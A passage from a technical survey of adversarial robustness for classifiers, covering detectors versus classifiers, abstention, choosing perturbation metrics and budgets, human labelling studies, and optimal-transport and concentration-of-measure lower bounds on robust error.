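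The theorem requires the direction to be random, because an adversary that can choose its own direction in feature space moves straight to a training example of another class and always wins. Attacks on real networks search for harmful directions, so the theorem covers them only to the extent that the attacker can't control how the network's features move.

### Detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

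Many proposed defences use a detector that examines each input separately and rejects those that look adversarial. The adversary again has a budget r, and the designers hope that detecting a change is easier than undoing it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is unlimited, adding a detector at most doubles the budget a defence can withstand.

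A detector is robust on x within distance r if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every z within r of x. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust on x within r/2. Given an input z, the classifier returns the detector's label if the detector accepts z. Otherwise, it searches the points within r/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. If z is within r/2 of x, such a point exists, because x itself is one. Any point the search finds is then within r of x by the triangle inequality, so its label is correct.

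In the earlier example on the unit interval, class 0 lies in [0, 0.4] and class 1 in [0.6, 1]. A detector that rejects every input between them makes no errors if the adversary moves inputs by less than 0.2. Tramèr's construction gives a rejected input such as 0.48 the label of the nearby accepted point 0.4. The resulting classifier has its threshold at 0.5 and makes no errors if the adversary moves inputs by less than 0.1.

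Conversely, a classifier that is robust within r/2 yields a detector that is robust within r. The detector rejects an input z whenever the classifier gives some point within r/2 of z a different label from z. Both constructions search the points near an input, which may take too long for neural networks, so neither is a practical defence. But they need no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

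The theorem gives a quick check on claims about detectors. One detector for CIFAR-10 was claimed to be 75% accurate under attack at a budget of 2.9 in Euclidean distance. This would imply a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier in 2021 reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, although none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

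If a paper doesn't report a detector's accuracy under attack, a reader can calculate a lower bound by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. Another CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies an accuracy of at least 56% at a budget of 4. The best classifier at a budget of 2 reached 10%. Defences with mathematically proven accuracy show no such discrepancy. The best proven classifier Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy at half the budget, and the corresponding detector had 37% at the full budget.

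This equivalence does not apply to Rejectron. It chooses what to reject only after seeing the test inputs, so there is no fixed detector from which to build a classifier.

### When abstention is a better choice than a budget

Abstention is most useful where no metric describes what attackers do. Goldwasser and colleagues cite research on explicit images online, which found that distributors evaded filters by making conspicuous changes, such as adding a large coloured rectangle. A perturbation budget small enough to keep changes imperceptible would exclude these attacks from the analysis, even though they occur in practice.

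Abstaining is also useful only if its penalty is much smaller than the penalty for an error. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a penalty of 1 to each error and a fixed penalty α to each abstention. Its algorithm chooses when to abstain by minimising the worst possible penalty over all classifiers that fit the training data. If the adversary alters a share q of the test inputs, the average penalty is at most αq plus a term of order d/n, up to logarithms. This bound avoids the √(d/n) term of PQ learning because it doesn't separately limit the rejection rate on genuine inputs. With q = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the first term is 0.03, whereas a classifier that must always answer could incur an average penalty of up to 0.3. When α is close to 1, abstaining brings almost no benefit.

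The defender also needs a stable labelling rule, and either batches of test inputs or true labels supplied afterwards. Most importantly, rejecting the attacker's input has to serve the defender's purpose. An upload filter loses little by holding back a suspicious image, but if a car's classifier abstains on every stop sign with a sticker on it, the attacker has succeeded, because the car needed the correct label. For such a task, the defender has to specify which changes to the sign leave it a stop sign, and train a classifier to answer correctly under all of them.

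## Choosing a metric and a budget that preserve the true label

A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, but if someone repaints it as a speed limit sign, its true label changes and a car should no longer stop there. A metric and a budget should allow the sticker and exclude the repainting. More generally, a competent judge should give every input in the perturbation set U(x) the same label as x. For photographs, the judge is usually a person with enough time to look. For a suspicious program, it may be an analyst who runs the program and watches what it does.

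Robust error is misleading if the perturbation set contains inputs whose true label differs from the original's. For example, if the ball around a handwritten 3 contains an image that everyone reads as a 5, the classifier must label that image a 3 to avoid an error.

### Distances between images

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, is a list of 3,072 numbers that give the red, green and blue values of each pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. On this scale, one brightness level in an ordinary image file is 1/255. Most work on robustness measures changes to this list with one of four norms. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference budgets in common use for CIFAR-10.

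| Norm | Size of a change | Usual budget | What the budget permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of values that differ | None agreed | Any change to a few values, even from black to white |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 12 values by 1 each, or all values by about 1/255 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes (Euclidean distance) | 0.5 | One value by 0.5, or all values by about 2.3/255 |
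| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 8/255 | All values by 8/255 each |

A budget in one norm implies a limit in the others. If an adversary moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 also permits moving a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one norm doesn't guarantee robustness in the other. One CIFAR-10 network that Scionis and colleagues tested had been trained against ℓ∞ changes. It kept 66.5% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget and 64.2% at the ℓ2 budget, but only 9.1% at the ℓ1 budget.

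Comparisons between defences also depend on the size of the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting accuracy as a curve over all budgets, which also lets readers look up the accuracy at the budget they need.

For lists of symbols rather than numbers, the counterpart of ℓ0 is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. Döttling and colleagues use a weighted version, in which each position i has a positive weight w_i:

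Δ_w(x, z) = sum of w_i over all positions i where x_i ≠ z_i.

Suppose the weights of the features the adversary changes must sum to less than 1. The adversary then cannot change a feature with weight 1, but can change up to nine features with weight 0.1. A feature can be given a higher weight because it matters more to the label or is harder for the adversary to change.

Learned perceptual distances are meant to match human judgement more closely. LPIPS, the best known, passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations in its inner layers, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it, which is harmless, gave a similar distance of 0.074, and resaving the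 image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. But LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, so an adversary can search for changes that it underestimates.

### An upper guide from the distance between classes

If inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart and the adversary moves an input by less than r, the input stays closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class makes no errors. In the unit interval example, the classes are 0.2 apart, which suggests a budget of 0.1. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels in four datasets.

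| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

A few bad examples can make this measurement too low. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, which would make the smallest distance between classes zero, and Yang and colleagues exclude that image along with one very noisy image. The measurement can also be too high, because adding examples can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it.

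A more serious problem is that the guide is based only on images in the dataset. The ball around a digit contains many other images, and a person may read some of them as another digit. On MNIST, half the distance between classes is 0.37, but the experiments below show that changes of 0.3 are enough to turn some digits into others. Half the distance is therefore an upper limit to start from, and the budget may have to be much smaller.

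Class separation is also a poor guide to the best training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training budget less than a fifth of the value based on class separation. On a two-dimensional dataset, the best budget was about twice the value based on class separation.

### Asking people to label altered images

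A more direct method is to show the altered images to people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

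By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. In the others, people could see no clear object. The same people were about 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, so the low resolution of the images doesn't explain these results.

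Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the altered test set at about 90%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target for this benchmark. The most robust network in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, reaches 75.28%, about 15 points below the human estimate. That human estimate is rough because it is based on three people and on attacks against a single network.

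The choice of attack affects the result as much as the size of the change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered 224-by-224-pixel photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and insect. The largest ℓ2 budget was 30, or about 20 brightness levels per color value if the change is spread evenly. Random changes of this size hardly affect people's answers, and changes computed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected them either. When Gaziv and colleagues computed the changes against a network trained to be robust, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

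Testing a budget with random noise can make it appear to preserve the true label when it doesn't. Human labelling studies used to set a budget should instead use perturbations computed against a robust network, since these are the most likely to change what people see.

Some studies instead test whether people can see the change. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face images, and at a budget of 4/255 they did no better than chance at picking the altered one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that changes to ballot images were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks that hide parts of an image from AI models, found that changes stand out most in uniform regions, so a single budget for the whole image may be too large for a clear sky and too small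 for grass.

A change that nobody can see won't alter the label people give, so limiting the budget to invisible changes is a cautious choice. But this excludes many changes that a classifier should withstand, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

### When the ball is too large

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for inputs altered so that the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. They call these invariance adversarial examples. The unchanged answer is a mistake under exact-in-the-ball error but correct under robust error.

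The researchers worked with MNIST because classifiers can withstand unusually large budgets on it. For each of 100 digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other classes, found the one closest to the digit, and used it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

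At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits, and editing by hand changed 26%. At 0.4, the program changed 37% and editing by hand changed 88%. Under ℓ0, the program changed the label of 55% of the digits, typically by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels. These percentages are lower bounds, since a better search might change more labels.

The attack also exposes a problem with proven robustness. One published classifier came with a proof that it gives the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST images under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it assumes that these changes preserve the true label. On the program's 100 examples at this budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

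Training against larger budgets made classifiers worse on these examples. On images whose label the ℓ0 attack had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while the five robust classifiers agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also found some harm from training with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1. A larger budget is therefore not always safer, because it can teach a classifier to ignore differences that change the true label.

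### When the metric is wrong

Reducing the budget does not help if the metric assigns a larger distance to a harmless change than to one that changes the label. Suppose a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels high on a black background, moves one pixel to the right. The digit stays the same, but 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The ℓ0 distance is 40, the ℓ2 distance is about 6.3, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Under ℓ0, this harmless shift is larger than the typical change of 25 pixels that made people read a different digit.

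No ℓ0 budget is right for this image if changing 25 pixels can also turn it into another digit. A budget of 20 excludes the shift, so the classifier may still fail on it, while a budget of 40 includes both the shift and images whose true label has changed. Photographs have the same problem: Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

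A distance is aligned with the judge if, for every input x, inputs with the same label as x are always closer to x than inputs with a different label. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify perfectly, by giving each input the label of its nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task, and in practice every metric is imperfectly aligned.

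One remedy is to replace the single ball with a list of permitted changes. A perturbation set for digits could include every rotation of up to a few degrees and every shift of up to two pixels, each followed by an ℓ∞ change within a small budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers against such a combination. These classifiers agreed with people more often on the invariance examples, but those trained with large ℓ∞ budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. The defender must also know in advance which transformations preserve the label. A 6 rotated by a few degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

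The metric that applies in practice may also be unknown during training. Döttling and colleagues point out that people do not notice small shifts, small rotations or changes to a few pixels, and that no single metric captures all of these exactly.

### Do attackers keep to a norm budget?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues object that papers on defences mostly study "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. Real attackers seldom need their changes to be small. A spammer can write a new message, because no one compares it with an earlier one. People who add coloured rectangles to explicit images to get past filters don't mind if viewers notice. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from plausible attackers and describe their motives, abilities and constraints.

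Defenders of norm balls usually reply that robustness within the ball is a minimal requirement. If an attacker can make every change in a small ball and others too, the robust error for the ball is a lower bound on the error under the real attack. For example, a classifier that fails at 8/255 also fails against an attacker who can make all the changes within that budget and more. A computer can also check whether a change is within the budget, so laboratories can compare results without asking people to judge each image.

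Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, provide some evidence that progress on norm balls reflects a broader improvement. For each class, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the images that a network confidently assigns to the class can vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy at 8/255 tended to have lower estimates, meaning they accept a narrower range of images. But even the most robust networks had estimates far above those for real photographs.

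Other experiments show that robustness in a norm ball does not ensure that a classifier labels images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four ImageNet classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They generated 1,008 images, each labeled differently by two of the classifiers, and 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, since each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, but none of the four did noticeably better than the others. A more informative test used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in generating the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

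In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied changes too large for any usual budget. The attack alters an image until people can hardly recognise it, while the network keeps its original answer with almost full confidence. At an ℓ2 distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, a second, independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network accuracy. Training against small changes did not make this attack less successful.

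The minimal-requirement reply to Gilmer and colleagues is therefore sound for negative results. Failure within a small, label-preserving ball is a real weakness, but success there is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can leave the ball. The reply also fails if the ball is too large, because a perturbation may then change the image's true label, and the answer counted as an error may be correct.

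### A contest without a metric

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest that replaced the norm ball with human judgement. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image that unambiguously showed one or the other. A defence could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident mistake broke it. The organisers planned to put forward promising defences every few weeks and pay a small prize to the first team to break each one. A warm-up round with fixed attacks came first.

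These rules remove the need to choose a metric, but people have to check every successful attack, and the task must have very clear classes. The contest also requires perfect performance on all valid images, whereas a benchmark with a norm budget can record partial progress. There seems to be no published report of a winning defence. A later competition, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), asked participants only for attacks, which could make large, visible changes as long as people still saw the same object.

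### Malware, patches and text

For many inputs, permitted changes are easier to describe by the effort they take or by what must keep working. Changing one byte of a malicious program can stop it from running, while adding a megabyte of unused data may not affect what it does. A suitable perturbation set contains the programs that still do the same harm and that the attacker can produce with acceptable effort. Testers can check that each altered program still works by running it in an isolated environment.

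Such costs need not form a metric. A metric requires the distance from x to z to equal the distance from z to x, but adding unused code to a program is often easy, whereas removing code without breaking the program can be hard. The definition of robust error needs only the set U(x), so a defender can list the allowed operations and their costs directly. The spam filtering game of Dalvi and colleagues already worked this way.

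A printed patch or sticker can have any colours but covers only a limited area. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 50 by 50 covers 5% of the pixels. It can change each of its 7,500 values by up to 1, so the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach about 87, compared with a usual budget of 3 for images of this size. A suitable perturbation set specifies the patch's maximum size and its possible positions (175 × 175 = 30,625 in this example). It should also include the angles, distances and lighting under which a camera may see the patch, and exclude positions where the patch hides the object.

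The number of changed words in a text doesn't reliably indicate whether its meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) cites AdvGLUE, a widely used robustness benchmark for language, for which about 90% of the texts altered by automatic attacks either changed the meaning or left human annotators in disagreement. A high success rate for a text attack therefore means little unless people check the altered texts. The paper proposes that annotators rate how acceptable each altered text is as a version of the original, on a scale from 1 to 5, and that a benchmark include only texts that all of them rate 4 or 5. *TaeBench* (2024), a benchmark of altered toxic messages, uses human judgements of whether a message is still toxic and whether it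 reads naturally.

Researchers have no agreed metric for changes to a large language model's prompt, and evaluators usually judge only whether the model's answer is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues found in 2025 that a stated constraint on attacks was missing. Without one, the success rates of two attacks are hard to compare, because one may have had far more freedom than the other. Models that also accept images are a partial exception, since an attack on the image can have a norm budget. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, for example, reports results at ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

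## Checking whether any classifier could withstand the budget

If the adversary can turn an input of class 0 and an input of class 1 into the same input z, any label the classifier gives z will be wrong for one of the two originals. Counting such pairs gives a lower bound on the robust error of every possible classifier. The count requires no training and no human judges, so a defender can test a budget before building a classifier.

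### The minimum for the interval example

On a line, two inputs can meet if they are at most 2r apart, because each can move r towards the other. In the unit interval example, class 0 fills [0, 0.4] with 60% of the probability and class 1 fills [0.6, 1] with 40%. Inputs of opposite classes are at least 0.2 apart, so none can meet when r is below 0.1, and the minimum is 0.

For a budget r between 0.1 and 0.3, we can pair each class 1 input x from 0.6 to 0.4 + 2r with the class 0 input at x − 2r. When r is 0.2, for example, 0.7 is paired with 0.3, and the adversary can move both to 0.5. The paired class 1 inputs span an interval of length 2r − 0.2, and since class 1 has density 1, their total probability is also 2r − 0.2. Class 0 has density 1.5, so it has enough probability to match them. The adversary can move both inputs in a pair to the same point, so the classifier errs on at least one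 of them. Its robust error is therefore at least 2r − 0.2.

A threshold at 0.4 + r achieves this. No class 0 input can cross it, and only class 1 inputs under 0.4 + 2r, whose total probability is exactly 2r − 0.2, can fall below it. At r = 0.3 every class 1 input has a partner, and the minimum error reaches 40%. It stays there for all larger budgets, because always answering 0 never does worse than 40%.

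| Budget r | Robust error of the threshold at 0.5 | Minimum robust error | A classifier that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | Threshold at 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 12.5% | 10% | Threshold at 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 20% | Threshold at 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 30% | Threshold at 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 40% | Always 0 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 40% | Always 0 |

At a budget of 0.2, 20 of the 25 percentage points of error come from the budget, and a better classifier could remove only the other five. Robust accuracy on this problem therefore can't exceed 80% at that budget, so a reported figure of 85% must be a mistake.

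The table also shows a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs. At a budget of 0.25, the best threshold is 0.65, which mislabels 5% of unaltered inputs. A threshold that labels all unaltered inputs correctly can be no higher than 0.6, and its robust error is at least 32.5%.

### The optimal-transport bound

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this pairing argument to any two distributions. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one probability distribution into another. Here, pairing x with x′ costs 0 if U(x) and U(x′) have an input in common, and 1 if they don't. Let C be the lowest average cost of pairing all of class 0 with all of class 1. If the classes are equally common,

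minimum robust error = (1 − C)/2.

For example, if the two classes on the interval each had 50% of the probability, half of each class could be paired at zero cost when r = 0.2. C would then be 0.5 and the minimum error 25%. The formula covers all measurable classifiers, so a defender limited to a particular kind of network may do worse but never better. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof using Strassen's theorem, a classical result about pairing two distributions.

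Bhagoji and colleagues solved the formula for two normal distributions with the same covariance, where a linear classifier is optimal. Suppose an input has 101 independent features, each with standard deviation 1. The first feature has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and each of the other hundred has mean 0.2 in the first class and −0.2 in the second. Without an adversary, the best classifier uses all the features and misclassifies 1.3% of inputs.

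An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift the hundred weak features to mean 0 in both classes, which makes them useless. The classifier with the lowest possible robust error for this budget ignores them. Its robust error is 21.2%, compared with 36% for the original classifier, but its error on unaltered inputs rises to 15.9%. No amount of data or computing power would give a defender both high accuracy on unaltered inputs and high robustness here.

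### Values for real data sets

For a finite data set, the calculation is a matching problem. Lines connect every two images of opposite classes that are at most 2r apart, and the problem is to find the largest set of lines in which no two share an image. If each class had 2,000 images and this set contained 500 lines, any classifier would make at least 500 errors among the 4,000 images, or 12.5%.

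Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve against the adversary on classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Under ℓ∞, this minimum was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, where it became 50%. At that budget, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

With more than two classes, checking pairs of examples is not enough. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) assign each example v a number q_v, the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst permitted change. If permitted changes can turn several examples of different classes into the same input, their q values must sum to at most 1. The highest possible robust accuracy is the maximum average of q under these constraints, weighted by how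 common each example is. Finding it is a linear program, which standard software can solve, and the method allows classes of unequal size.

For three equally common examples, one from each of three classes, the minimum error is 2/3 if the budget allows all three to be perturbed into the same input. If it allows this for every two of them but not for all three, the minimum is 1/2, which a classifier achieves by choosing at random between the two possible classes. A classifier without randomness can get only one of the three right in either case. With two classes, randomness doesn't lower the minimum error.

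In practice, the larger groups hardly matter at moderate budgets. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and adding them to the program didn't change the result. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) likewise found almost no difference between using pairs and groups of three when the minimum error was below 30%.

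Dai and colleagues compared the minimum with the best classifiers of the time whose robustness had a mathematical proof.

| Data set | ℓ2 budget | Minimum robust error on the training images | Best proven robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

Classifiers with no proof of robustness also had higher error than the minimum any classifier could achieve. On three classes of CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships), a network trained against attacks couldn't get much below 60% error at a budget where that minimum was close to 0. The budget therefore doesn't explain these classifiers' high error on these images.

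A minimum of 0 means only that the images in the data set are far enough apart. A classifier might still be unable to achieve zero error on new images, because a larger sample would contain closer pairs. For two classes of CIFAR-10, Pydi and Jog found a minimum of 0 up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the usual one, and also at an ℓ2 budget of 3. To try to account for images outside the sample, they then replaced each image with a cloud of normally distributed noise around it, and the minimum at the ℓ2 budget rose to at least 25%. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes, so 25% isn't an estimate for real photographs. But the result shows how much the minimum depends on what lies between the sampled images.

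A positive minimum proves that the budget is too large for the data set. A minimum of 0 is much weaker evidence, because the budget can still be far too large, as on MNIST, where people read some digits differently after an ℓ∞ change of 0.3.

### Many classes and other losses

Most networks are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss rather than the number of errors. This loss is −ln p when the network gives the correct label probability p. A defender who wants to know whether a training run could still improve needs the minimum of that loss. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computes it for two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to any number of classes and a broad family of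 losses. For cross-entropy, the constraints on the q values stay the same, but the defender maximises the weighted average of ln q instead of q.

The interval example shows the difference. At a budget of 0.5 the adversary can move every input to 0.5. The best a network can do there is to give class 0 a probability of 60% and class 1 a probability of 40%, for a loss of

−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

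The minimum error of 0.40 is also a lower limit on the cross-entropy, since 1 − p never exceeds −ln p, but it is a weak one. If training levels off at a loss of 0.70, there is almost no room for improvement, because the tighter limit is 0.67. Comparing the loss with 0.40 would wrongly suggest that there is plenty.

García Trillos and García Trillos computed such limits for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The limit for cross-entropy was higher than the limit for errors, as expected. The curves rose in steps under ℓ∞ because the distances between images cluster around certain values.

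### Concentration of measure

Under exact-in-the-ball error, the true labelling function withstands every budget, but a learner seldom finds it exactly. The inputs that the learned classifier gets wrong form a region E. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that isn't extremely small is close to almost every input, a property called concentration of measure.

For uniformly random strings of n bits, if E has probability ε, then all but a share δ of the strings are within

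√(n · ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n · ln(1/δ)/2)

bit flips of E. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose f is a function of n independent bits, and changing any one bit changes f by at most 1. Then f is at least t below its mean with probability at most exp(−2t²/n), and at least t above its mean with probability at most the same number.

1. Let f(x) be the number of flips needed to get from x to E, and let m be its mean. One flip changes f by at most 1, so the inequality applies.
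2. On E itself f is 0, which is m below the mean. The probability of E is therefore at most exp(−2m²/n). Since this probability is ε, m is at most √(n · ln(1/ε)/2).
3. The strings that need m + t flips or more have probability at most exp(−2t²/n). This equals δ when t = √(n · ln(1/δ)/2), and adding the two square roots gives the result.

With n = 10,000, ε = 1% and δ = 50%, the two terms are 151.7 and 58.9. If a classifier errs on 1% of random strings, an adversary can therefore reach an error from at least half of all strings by flipping about 211 bits, or 2% of them. Reaching an error from 99% of strings takes about 304 flips. The number of flips grows only with the square root of n, so with a million bits, flipping 0.2% of them is enough to reach an error from half the strings.

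These figures somewhat understate what the adversary can do. If the errors are the strings with at least 5,117 ones, about 1% of the total, then every string with at least 5,000 ones, or half of the total, is within 117 flips of an error.

Better training offers limited help, because the theorem implies that at most half of the strings are safe from 500 flips unless the classifier's ordinary error is below about 1 in 10^17.

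Under constant-in-the-ball error, we can use the same formula to detect a badly chosen budget. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 on half of the strings and 1 on the other half. With ε = 50% and δ = 1%, 99% of strings are within 211 flips of a string labelled 0, and 99% are within 211 flips of one labelled 1. At least 98% of strings are therefore within 211 flips of both, so the classifier's robust error at that budget is at least 98%. The same bound applies to the true labelling function if it divides the strings evenly.

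Similar limits apply to spaces other than bit strings. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies points on two concentric spheres in high dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, if 1% of the surface is misclassified, at least half of all points lie within about 0.10 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves such limits for a general family of concentrated spaces.

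Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated images as points in a cube, with each pixel between 0 and 1. Their limit on robustness applies to classes whose probability density has an upper bound, and the higher that bound, the weaker the limit. A class that occupies only a tiny part of the cube must have a very high density somewhere, so the limit may be too weak to rule out a robust classifier for it.

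The main reply to all such theorems is that natural data may be much less concentrated than uniform bits or spheres. McDiarmid's inequality needs independent bits, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. In the extreme case, all n bits of a string are always equal. Then only two strings occur, all zeros and all ones, and a region with half the probability can be n flips from the other half, which is the largest distance possible.

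In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure whether any classifier could withstand the budget. They searched the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for a region that holds a given share of the data but has few other images within the budget. A classifier whose errors filled such a region would be fairly robust. The regions they found would give a much lower error under attack than the best trained classifiers had, so they concluded that concentration can't be the only reason those classifiers fail.

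The measurement searches only among regions of simple shapes, which makes the conclusion safer, since a wider search could only find better regions. A more serious weakness could be that it estimates a high-dimensional distribution from a limited sample, for the same reason that a minimum of 0 on a finite data set proves little. Exact-in-the-ball error also counts mistakes on inputs that never occur naturally, and low concentration does not protect against those.

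Bhagoji and colleagues point out two advantages of the transport bound over concentration results. Concentration results start from a classifier's ordinary error, so they give no bound for a classifier that has none. They also apply only above some critical budget. The threshold at 0.5 on the interval has no ordinary error, yet pairing shows that it must fail on at least 20% of inputs at a budget of 0.2.

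### A logarithmic limit on what can be learned

A learner can need more than polynomially many examples even at budgets far below √n. Gourdeau studied monotone conjunctions, rules that give label 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. On uniformly random strings, a learner can robustly learn these rules, in the exact-in-the-ball sense, from a number of examples polynomial in n if the adversary may flip on the order of log n bits. The number of examples required is at least exponential in the budget, so no learner can succeed with polynomially many examples if the budget grows faster than log n. The same lower bound holds for every larger class that contains the conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

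An example with a budget of ten flips shows why. Consider two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bit in common. Each gives label 1 to about one string in a million. With 10,000 random examples, there is a 98% chance that every label is 0 under both conjunctions, in which case the learner can't tell them apart. This doesn't matter in ordinary learning, because always answering 0 is wrong on only about one string in a million.

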